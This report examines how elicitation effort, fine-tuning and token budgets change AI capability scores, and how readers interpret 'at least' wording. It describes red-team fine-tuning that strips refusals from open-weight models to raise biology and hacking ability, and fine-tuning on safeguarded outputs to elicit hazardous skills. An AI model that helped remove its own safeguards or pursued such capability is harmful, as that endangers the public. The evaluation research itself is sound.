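Once a company releases an open-weight model, it can't stop others from retraining it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe retraining gpt-oss before OpenAI released it, to try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

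In biology, the retrained model improved substantially on many tests. The released version scored zero on one set of questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human experts' baseline. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team trained it specifically for that.

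Hacking gave a different result. The team trained the model on 264 exercises, but its score on the hardest ones rose only slightly, within the margin of error. No version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model had not been refusing these tasks, and browsing produced useful information only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. The team tried three further techniques, and none added more than four points.

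OpenAI is better at training models than nearly any attacker, so these scores are closer to an upper bound than ordinary test scores are. They are still not a firm upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that others had got better results with more elaborate scaffolds.

An upper bound can also go out of date when a stronger model appears. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on the outputs of a more capable commercial model. In one hazardous field, this closed between 25 and 39 percent of the gap between them and the commercial model. Training them on textbooks or on their own outputs helped little or made them worse. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model today can't measure how much it might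 improve if trained on the outputs of a model released next year.

### When to expect a large gap

The measured gains range from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale. The table adds two earlier cases that Petrov and Volkov describe, in which researchers got much higher scores on tests that others had already published. It also includes two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites.

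| What changed | Before | After | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modified agent on Meta's test of one type of memory flaw | 5% | 100% | Petrov and Volkov |
| Five weeks of work on a hacking test with GPT-4o | 40% | 92% | Petrov and Volkov |
| Low to high elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software test | 33% | 62% | *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | METR |
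| Standardized scaffold to Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 55.4% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| METR's scaffold work on post-trained GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | METR |
| Open-source scaffold to Anthropic's own, Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 80.9% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |

Prompting, tools and fine-tuning tend to add a lot to a score when the first attempt was weak, for example because the testers used a raw model, counted refusals as failures or left out a tool that the task requires. They tend to add little when the developer has already trained the model for similar work and experienced testers have tuned the scaffold. The gain also depends on the first score, since a model that already solves 78 percent of the tasks can gain at most 22 percentage points.

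Tests may miss more ability in a field that developers have not trained for, as METR suspected, but OpenAI's hacking result shows that specialized training does not always bring it out. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* set out to test whether gaps are smaller for the most capable models. If they are, that would help explain the recent small differences, but it isn't safe to assume this for a new model in a new field.

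The table cannot provide a standard correction, because the tests differ too much to average and large gaps probably attract more attention than small ones. The reason the model failed is a better guide to the size of a particular gap. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures, which testers could easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix. If most failures in the logs are things like a missing tool or a misread instruction, the score will probably rise once somebody fixes them. If the model had everything it needed and still reasoned badly, a quick improvement is less likely.

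### Matching the effort to an attacker

AISI has turned this kind of work into a checklist for its own researchers. AISI asks them to set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They then look for glaring failures, make sure the model can use its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They record what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. AISI admits that some of this remains a craft, and it treats some of its advice on prompts and scaffolds as provisional.

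The checklist makes a test more thorough, but evaluators still have to decide how much effort is enough. AISI relates that effort to types of malicious actor, who differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford. A test that represents a lone amateur might use public scaffolds and ordinary prompts. One that represents a well-funded group with its own specialists should include fine-tuning and expert help with prompts, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss partly did.

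*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company policy under which the resources spent on elicitation should reflect those available to the actors in each threat scenario. It gives the policy 75 percent on this point and calls for more detail about those resources. The request is reasonable, because a useful statement would name the attacker, the money and expertise the attacker is assumed to have, and the techniques the testers tried.

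AISI also sees elicitation as a possible forecasting method, because the performance a strong team can get from a model today may indicate what ordinary users will get from later models. AISI describes this as promising, so an official should treat such a forecast as a rough indication.

### Published research often leaves out the setup

Officials and their advisers also rely on academic papers, many of which do not give enough detail to estimate how far a score understates what a model can do. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, covers 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the roughly 4,800 papers available in full, only 18.4 percent gave the date of the test. Many newer models can reason before they answer, which often improves the result considerably. Only 21.2 percent of the full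 papers on such models said whether the researchers had switched this on, and 2.2 percent of abstracts did.

The audit estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. A paper might test a cheap model without tools or reasoning and report that AI fails at diagnosis. An adviser who reads only the abstract would not know that a better setup existed.

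The audit measures a "publication elicitation gap," which differs from the elicitation gap as used here. This is the gap between the model tested in a paper and the best model publicly available when the researchers ran the test, so it mostly reflects the choice of an older or cheaper model. The median gap was 10.45 points on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure calls for some caution because the auditors had to estimate the test date for most papers, and the median was 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated a date and had a model on the index.

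The auditors used a language model to read the papers and estimate that their search found about 60 percent of the relevant work in the areas they checked. They did not repeat any of the tests. Some of the reported failures might persist with the best current model and a good scaffold, but a reader usually can't tell which from the paper alone.

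## How much a larger computing budget can add

Evaluators can also keep the method the same and raise the token budget. With b₁ as the original budget and b₂ as the larger one:

gain from budget = S(e, b₂) − S(e, b₁)

A capability curve plots the test score against the computing budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting the whole curve, because a single score is only one point on it. Evaluators cap budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable, but an attacker has no reason to stop at the same cap.

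### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

An agent uses tokens at every step, and longer tasks have more steps. AISI measured this on 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. For each task it took the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve it, and compared that number with the time a skilled person would take. With T as the tokens and t as the human time:

T is roughly proportional to tᵃ, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

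Doubling the human time therefore multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long one and billions for a week of work. These figures rise faster than the formula does, so they are only a rough guide. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI has checked the trend only in these two fields.

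If a test allows 2.5 million tokens per task, the model gets a full attempt at the short tasks but runs out partway through the long ones. A plain count of successes doesn't distinguish running out of tokens from failing with plenty left. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) treats a run that hits its cap as censored, a statistical term for a measurement that ended before the event it was timing. The evaluators learn only that the model would have needed more tokens than the cap allowed, if it could have solved the task at all.

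A larger budget can raise a score abruptly. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent capped at 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 runs, because it used up its budget before writing anything. With twice the budget, it passed 32 of 62.

AISI's best-known example is The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model starts with a foothold in a small, undefended network and has to steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy sensitive data out of a protected database. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could do it.

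However, a large budget was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which stopped making progress well before the end even though AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI has since built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models named in the title solved the hardest one in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off.

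### What AISI found when it raised the cap

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published tests of models released up to November 2025, using their own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the model). Both used software that condenses the earlier part of a long run so the model can keep working. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

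Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30 percent with 50 million. That increase is 4.6 doublings, each adding a little over 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

At the 50-million cap, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and at most $60, which an attacker could easily afford. Running 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost an evaluator about $10,000 per model. The study covered only hacking, had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

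AISI researchers then tried the same approach in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 12 models on seven tests, though only two models took all seven. The main experiment ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests, with one simple scaffold and ten attempts per task. Models could submit an answer, reconsider and submit again, up to 999 times. In half the attempts, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct. For the other two tests, The Last Ones and a set of 71 smaller hacking exercises, the researchers reused AISI's results.

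The table compares the usual budget for each of the five tests with the larger one. Where published budgets vary, it uses the top of the range. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated as the gain divided by log₁₀(b₂/b₁).

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | about 12 |
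| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench came from raising the token budget by less than 50%. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain was nearly as large as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. Some published TerminalBench results used budgets of about 1 million tokens, so they may be too low by much more than 1.3 points. The two largest gains have margins of error of plus or minus 10 or 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. On the 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

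A larger budget also lengthens the estimated time horizon. For hacking, AISI uses a horizon based on 80 percent success instead of 50. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased its estimate for the best current models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend for models released over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. For example, a horizon that doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget would double about every 3 months at the larger one.

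The direction of that change is more certain than the 14-hour figure. AISI lists the longest task in this set at 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more, so 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for tracking trends, although it acknowledges that results under the cap understate what models can do. Without the cap, the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI's trend figures are therefore a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with a particular model.

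### One long attempt or many short ones

An actor can spend a large budget on one long attempt or divide it among several shorter ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k attempts:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of its original 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which suggests a chance of success of about 30 percent per attempt. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 66 percent in three attempts, 83 percent in five and 97 percent in ten. But ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent. The chance of at least one success in five attempts could therefore be as low as 43 percent or as high as 99 percent.

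The formula is easy to misuse with an average score. Suppose a model solves 5 of 100 tasks. If it has a 5 percent chance on every task, it would solve about 40 of them given ten attempts at each. If it always solves the same 5 and no others, it would still solve only 5. Evaluators need the success rate for each task to tell these cases apart.

Attempts are often not independent either, because a model may make the same mistake every time, as Jo's did in the car wash example. In a real attack, one failed attempt might alert the defenders and spoil the next. If the budget for each attempt is too small, p may be zero. Ten attempts at The Last Ones with 3 million tokens each would probably all fail, while one attempt with 30 million might succeed.

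McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. At the largest budgets, ten attempts raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42 to 61 percent. They added 6 points on TerminalBench and only 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget helped only above about 23 million tokens, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath some did better with one long attempt.

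Independent attempts also offer a standard for judging whether an agent is still using a long session well. If one team makes ten attempts at a problem and an equally skilled team makes one, the first team has a 10 in 11 chance of producing the best attempt. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used this rule to assess four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Several agents at first improved faster than fresh attempts would have, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than that.

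On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues got a better result by dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions than by using one long session or ten short ones. By their ratings, the three sessions would produce the better solution in about 82 percent of comparisons with the long session and 89 percent with the ten short ones. An evaluator who tries only one way of dividing the budget may therefore miss a better score that an attacker could get for the same money.

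### Tests where a larger budget adds little

HealthBench is the clearest exception to AISI's findings. The models answer medical questions without tools, and a grader scores the answers against criteria written by doctors. All six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 10 million added almost nothing. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A model that doesn't know a medical fact can't find it by thinking longer. McFadyen and colleagues think the scaffold or the grader may also have hidden some improvement.

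On some software tests, a larger budget adds little. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose only 0.3 points when the budget nearly doubled, and METR found that four times as many tokens barely changed the result for Claude Code. Budgets for these tests are already large, so most of the available gain may come at smaller budgets. AISI reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25 percent between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

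Even on hacking tests, a larger budget doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by several governments in which two models gained almost nothing beyond 2.5 million tokens on two public hacking tests. Part of the explanation is that one model repeated the same action at least three times in a row in 29 percent of its runs, and the other gave up in about 40 percent of its failed runs. AISI says that most models behaved roughly like this until late 2025, so the result may not apply to newer ones. Some tasks also had faults that no budget would fix, such as instructions that named the wrong file.

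*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that higher token use was not associated with higher success on coding tasks. This is weaker evidence against larger budgets than it seems, because agents use more tokens when they are struggling. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, failed runs took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. To measure the effect of a larger budget, evaluators have to vary the budget and compare the results.

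A larger budget can also make a result worse. In an astronomy task from *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An agent with little information about the task scored −0.43 with a short budget and −0.71 with a long one, apparently because it pursued a wrong approach further. With more information, the longer budget improved the score from −0.61 to −0.38. The drop doesn't reduce the model's capability as defined here, since an actor can choose the shorter budget, but it means the largest budget isn't always the best test.

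Agents may also leave much of their budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both research runs used less than half of the money budgeted for model use, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. In joelbkr's post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, METR researchers describe a test with a 10-hour limit on which several models stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher. A report should therefore give the number of tokens the model used as well as the cap.

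### Help that an attacker may not have

Telling a model whether its answer is correct can make a larger budget look more useful than it would be in practice. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points when the model received this feedback and 9 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro the figures were 16 and 13. The difference was not statistically significant on the other three tests.

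McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model received no feedback. Someone using the model would still have to work out which answer was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most tests, especially HealthBench.

A score that depends on feedback is not a lower bound for an actor who cannot get that feedback. An intruder can usually tell whether an attack on a computer has worked, so it is fair to assume feedback for hacking, and AISI's hacking tests included it. Someone who asks for a laboratory procedure, however, may be unable to check the answer without doing the experiment.

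Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the grader accepts a fraction f of wrong answers, the chance of at least one false success in k independent wrong attempts is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. With an f of 1 percent, that is about 10 percent after ten attempts and 63 percent after a hundred. McFadyen and colleagues checked their grader for Humanity's Last Exam and found an error rate of 0.05 percent, too low to explain the gain on that test.

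The evidence from HealthBench is less clear. Ten short attempts raised the average share of passes from 50 to 78 percent, but some of that gain may not be real, because the grader's scores were noisy and counting the best of ten attempts favors answers that the grader overrated. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors go equally in both directions and cancel out, but they would do so in an average, not when only the best attempt counts.

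### Deciding when to stop

If the score is still rising at the token cap, it is a lower bound for anyone who can use the same setup and afford more tokens. If it has levelled off, more tokens would probably add little under the same protocol, meaning the scaffold, the feedback and the way the evaluators divided the budget. A different protocol might still give a much higher score.

*Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. Taking the best of several independent attempts solved 80 percent of them with 1,000 tokens and did no better with 5,000. When the model instead used feedback to revise its work, it solved 58 percent with 1,000 tokens, 93 percent with 5,000, and more than 97 percent with 20,000. Someone who saw only the first method's results could have mistaken 80 percent for the model's limit.

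AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for its tests, by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. Below that budget, a failure may show only that the evaluators stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues describe one way to check whether a curve has leveled off. They compare the score at the full budget b with the score at half of it:

slope at the cap = [S(e, b) − S(e, b/2)] / log₁₀ 2

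They count growth as weak if the slope is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in the token budget. If a model solves 45 percent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 48 percent with 50 million, the slope is about 10, so the evaluators should raise the cap. But a slope of 1 means a difference of only 0.3 points between those two budgets. In a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, that difference is one or two runs out of 500, so luck could easily make a rising curve look flat.

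Evaluators should also look at how the failed runs ended. Without feedback, at least 92 percent of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept giving the same answer. A higher token cap would not have helped those runs, though a better prompt might have. On TerminalBench, about a third of the unsolved runs ran out of tokens.

The smallest budget that gives an informative score will differ between models. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with an average of 11.2 million tokens per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may also be too small for a new one that can make use of more tokens.

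Cost per success, which Irregular proposed as a measure, helps to decide how much budget is realistic. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes:

cost per success = average cost of an attempt / success rate

In this invented example, the same model attempts a set of difficult tasks with three different caps:

| Token cap | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
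|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $4 | 10% | $40 |
| 50 million | $12 | 20% | $60 |

The computing used per solved task is lowest at a moderate cap, because nearly every attempt fails under a very low cap, and a very high one allows long runs that were never going to succeed. AISI also found this pattern in its own data and suggests using it to choose a budget. In the power electronics study, doubling the cap cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of 8 to 14, which suggests that the original cap was far too low.

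The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible estimate of what an attacker with little money would choose, but the model can do more with a larger one. In the example, it solves twice as many tasks with the largest cap, and a government would gladly pay $60 per success instead of $40. If the model never succeeds, cost per success is undefined, and the evaluators learn only how much they spent without a result.

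The cost of human labor is another reference point for budgets on difficult tasks. The METR researchers suggest letting a model work until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would for the same task. They note that agents on one machine-learning test spent at most a few dollars on problems that would take hundreds of dollars of human work. METR (2026) adds that a score at one reasonable budget is enough when the curve is nearly flat, so evaluators don't need a large budget for every test.

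Any limit based on cost will also go out of date. As tokens get cheaper, a hobbyist may be able to afford a computing budget that only a company can afford this year. The hobbyist's best possible score can then rise even though the model hasn't changed.

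## How lay readers understand "at least" and "could be higher"

Readers may not understand "at least 38 percent" the way an evaluator means it, as a lower bound that implies no ceiling. Psychologists and linguists have tested how people understand such phrases, using questions about crowds, floods, driving distances and official statistics. Most participants were students, paid online volunteers or members of the public. None of the experiments described below asked officials to interpret an AI test score, so applying the results to a briefing requires some inference, and some results apply better than others.

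### The unstated ceiling

People tend to read "at least 100" as "100 or slightly more." In *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012) told 1,200 people online that a newspaper had reported the attendance at a public meeting. Each person saw one phrase, such as "at least 100 people," and gave either a single estimate or a range. The table gives the median answers.

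| Phrase | Single estimate | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 | 101 | 125 |
| More than 100 | 110 | 149 |
| At least 110 | 110 | 125 |
| More than 110 | 112 | 127.5 |
| At least 93 | 93 | 100 |
| More than 93 | 94 | 100 |

Listeners expect an informed and cooperative speaker to give the most useful number available. If 200 people had come, the newspaper would have written "at least 200," so readers conclude that fewer came. Linguists call this kind of unstated conclusion a scalar implicature. Of the 60 participants who explained their reasoning, 25 mentioned a specific number that the newspaper could have used but didn't.

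The ceiling readers infer depends on how round the number is. Someone who says "at least 100" seems to be counting in fifties or hundreds, so the next number they would mention is 150 or 200. Someone who says "at least 93" seems to be counting precisely, and would surely have said 100 if the crowd had been that large.

Suppose a model scored 38 percent, as GPT-4 did in METR's 2024 experiment, and a better method would get 70 percent from it. "At least 38 percent" is true, but because 38 is not a round number, a reader may assume that the evaluators would have said "at least 40" or "at least 50" if they could. The reader's best guess would be about 38, with a ceiling between 40 and 50. Even if the reader allowed for half as much again, as people did with "more than 100," the ceiling would be only 57. If a policy set its threshold at 60 percent, the reader would think the model was safely below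 it when it was 10 points above. The reader's estimates here are extrapolated, because the experiment that tested "more than 100" used head counts instead of percentages.

Adding a ceiling makes sense when the source is a newspaper that could have found out roughly how many people came, but not when it is a capability test, because the evaluators don't know the higher figure either. Cummins and colleagues note that the implicature arises only if the listener presumes that the speaker knows whether the stronger statement is true. An official who understood that the evaluators had tried only a few methods would have little reason to add a ceiling. But the official can't learn this from the words "at least", since people also use them when they know the exact figure.

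Readers infer a wider range when the speaker has another reason to use the number. In a later experiment, 400 people read a dialogue in which a customer owned "more than 60" or "fewer than 60" CDs. For "more than 60," the median top of the range was 80. It rose to 100 when the salesperson had first mentioned that a storage unit held 60 CDs, which gave the customer a reason to repeat that number. Similarly, readers might infer a higher upper limit from "at least 50 percent" if they know that 50 is the policy's threshold. The effect is not entirely reliable. In an experiment with 45 people, it appeared for "fewer than," but there was no significant effect for "more than."

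*Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals* treats the ceiling as gradual. On this account, listeners already have a sense of how likely each value is, and they adjust it when they hear the phrase. An official who knows that better methods have raised other scores by 30 points would therefore consider scores well above 38 more likely than would an official who has never heard of elicitation.

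### Why "at least" can also sound alarming

"At least" keeps the reader's estimate low but draws attention to how large the number is. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, gives the example of a product that costs between $100 and $150. Saying it costs "at least $100" makes it sound expensive, while "less than $150" makes it sound affordable, even though $100 is the smaller number.

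Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, studied this in three experiments with climate forecasts. Participants thought of reasons why an event might happen when the forecast gave it an "over X percent" chance, but more often thought of reasons why it might not when the forecast said "under Y percent". For example, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30 percent" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly explained why it would melt, while those who read "under 50 percent" mostly explained why the melting might slow down. Participants could also read a trend into the wording, taking "over" to suggest that the chance had been rising.

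What people focus on can affect what they recommend. Teigen describes an earlier experiment about a patient considering a new treatment for migraine. Nearly all participants recommended the treatment when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People take both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35 percent. Among participants who saw only numbers, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

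An official who reads "at least 38 percent" may therefore think mainly about what the model can do and assume that its scores are climbing, which a single test can't show. The same official may still put the model's ability at about 38 percent. The phrase could thus make readers worry too much about the trend and too little about the model's current ability, although none of these experiments measured both reactions in the same people.

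But "at least" is a fairly weak warning. In three studies, Halberg and Teigen (*Framing of imprecise quantities*, 2009) found that people use phrases like "more than" more often than phrases like "less than" and consider them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. People use "more than" for large quantities but also as a default. "Less than" sounds like a denial that the number is higher, so it is a clearer sign of what the speaker wants to get across. If a model scores 45 percent, "less than 50 percent" is probably a stronger reassurance than "more than 40 percent" is a warning.

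### Saying "certain" or "could" instead

An evaluator might avoid "at least" by saying that the score is certain. In nine studies with 2,784 participants, Teigen and Juanchich (2024, *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*) found that people often take "certain" to mean "at least." For example, people told it is certain that Henry made four errors often think he may have made five.

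In one of the studies, 299 people compared plain estimates with estimates described as certain. This table shows how many took each one to mean "at least":

| Estimate | Plain statement | Described as certain |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two towns | 2% | 10% |
| Future rise in sea level | 13% | 28% |
| How far a plane can fly without refueling | 16% | 32% |

The plane example is the closest match to an AI score, because a plane that can fly 1,500 miles can also fly 1,000. Even in this example, only a third of participants read "certain" as "at least," so the word is a poor substitute. Even fewer read the plain number that way. If a briefing gives only a model's score of 38 percent, most readers will probably take it as an exact or approximate measure of the model's ability.

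Claiming certainty does not reliably make a speaker more convincing either. On the sea-level question, 59 percent of participants found the plain forecast more trustworthy than one that began "I am certain." But in the previous study, which used "it is certain," 69 percent preferred the forecast that claimed certainty.

"Could" creates a different problem when a number follows it, because readers are likely to take the number as the maximum. Teigen describes studies in which people learned that batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Asked how long a battery "can" last, they chose 3.5 hours, even when as few as 5 to 10 percent lasted that long. People use "could" in much the same way. An evaluator who writes that a model "could reach 50 percent" may mean 50 as an example, but readers are likely to conclude that the model can't score higher.

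### How people judge an estimate afterwards

When another team gets a higher score from the same model, officials have to decide whether the original evaluators were wrong. *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018) studied how people make this kind of judgment. In one experiment, 248 Americans read two geologists' flood forecasts. One gave a 50 percent probability that the water would extend 4 to 7 kilometers, and the other gave a 90 percent probability that it would extend 2 to 9 kilometers. The forecasts are compatible, since the narrower one covers only the middle of the possible outcomes.

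Participants then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 kilometers, depending on their group. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right), they gave the wide forecast an average of 6.1 and the narrow one 3.2. They treated the narrow forecast as mostly wrong even though the geologist had given it only a 50% chance of being right. In another experiment, 170 Norwegian students rated a range that missed the outcome lower than one that included it, even though the "most likely" value in the range that missed was closer to the outcome. Being good with numbers did not appear to reduce the effect.

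METR's 38 percent had a margin of error of 6 points, so a briefing might have given the result as "32 to 44 percent." That range allowed only for chance, not for a better method. If another team then got 70 percent with a better scaffold, many readers would probably conclude, mistakenly, that METR had been wrong.

"At least 38 percent" should hold up better, because a later score of 70 is consistent with it. The experiments did not test this wording, but one offers some indirect support. Among 195 students, most expected a forecaster with a range of 20 to 60 centimeters to say that a lake "can" rise by 60. When the lake rose by 70, they still considered that forecast fairly accurate. People may be more forgiving when the wording allows for a higher result.

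Giving a wider range can make an expert look less competent at first. In a related experiment with 250 Americans, 88 percent thought a geologist who gave a narrow range was more certain than one who gave a wide range, and 87 percent thought the first geologist used more advanced models. When the outcome fell outside the narrow range, participants rated the narrow forecast as less correct.

### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

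Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure for unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw the figure alone, another also saw a range, and a third saw the figure with a sentence explaining that it was somewhat uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower." Average trust in the number was 4.5 out of 7 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the sentence. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant.

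Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled the four online experiments and measured each effect as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Wording, compared with the figure alone | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| "Could be higher or lower" | −0.55 | −0.21 |

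On the BBC website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Some other wordings also made little difference. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make a number seem more uncertain. How uncertain the number seemed also did not change significantly with the width of the range, or with whether the number was said to be possibly "slightly," "somewhat" or "a lot" higher or lower. Changing "could be higher" to "could be much higher" may therefore have less effect than an evaluator expects.

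*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17 percent of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. The sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points, while the range had no significant effect on it. In a second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, the sentence again lowered trust in the number, the range did not increase it, and neither affected trust in the source.

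*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes from the 2020 paper that it is fine to express uncertainty to the public in numbers. That is a fair reading of the results for ranges, but the results for the vaguer sentence are more relevant to AI test scores. "The score could be higher" gives no amount, and evaluators can't easily replace it with a range because nobody knows where the range should end.

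Neither team tested a warning that a number could only be higher. Teigen notes that researchers don't know whether people trust one-sided estimates more or less than full ranges. He cites the nearest evidence, a study by Howe and colleagues in which people trusted worst-case climate predictions less than full ranges.

Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had not realized a figure was uncertain should rely on it less once they know. But a sound lower bound is uncertain in only one direction. An official who hears "could be higher" and decides that the score is unreliable may disregard even the minimum the evaluators have established.

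### When warnings come to nothing

If every report warns that the score could be higher, officials may stop paying attention. Research on false alarms gives some idea of how likely this is. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads overnight, after seeing a temperature forecast and a decision aid's recommendation. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. The researchers varied how often the aid recommended salt on nights that stayed above freezing.

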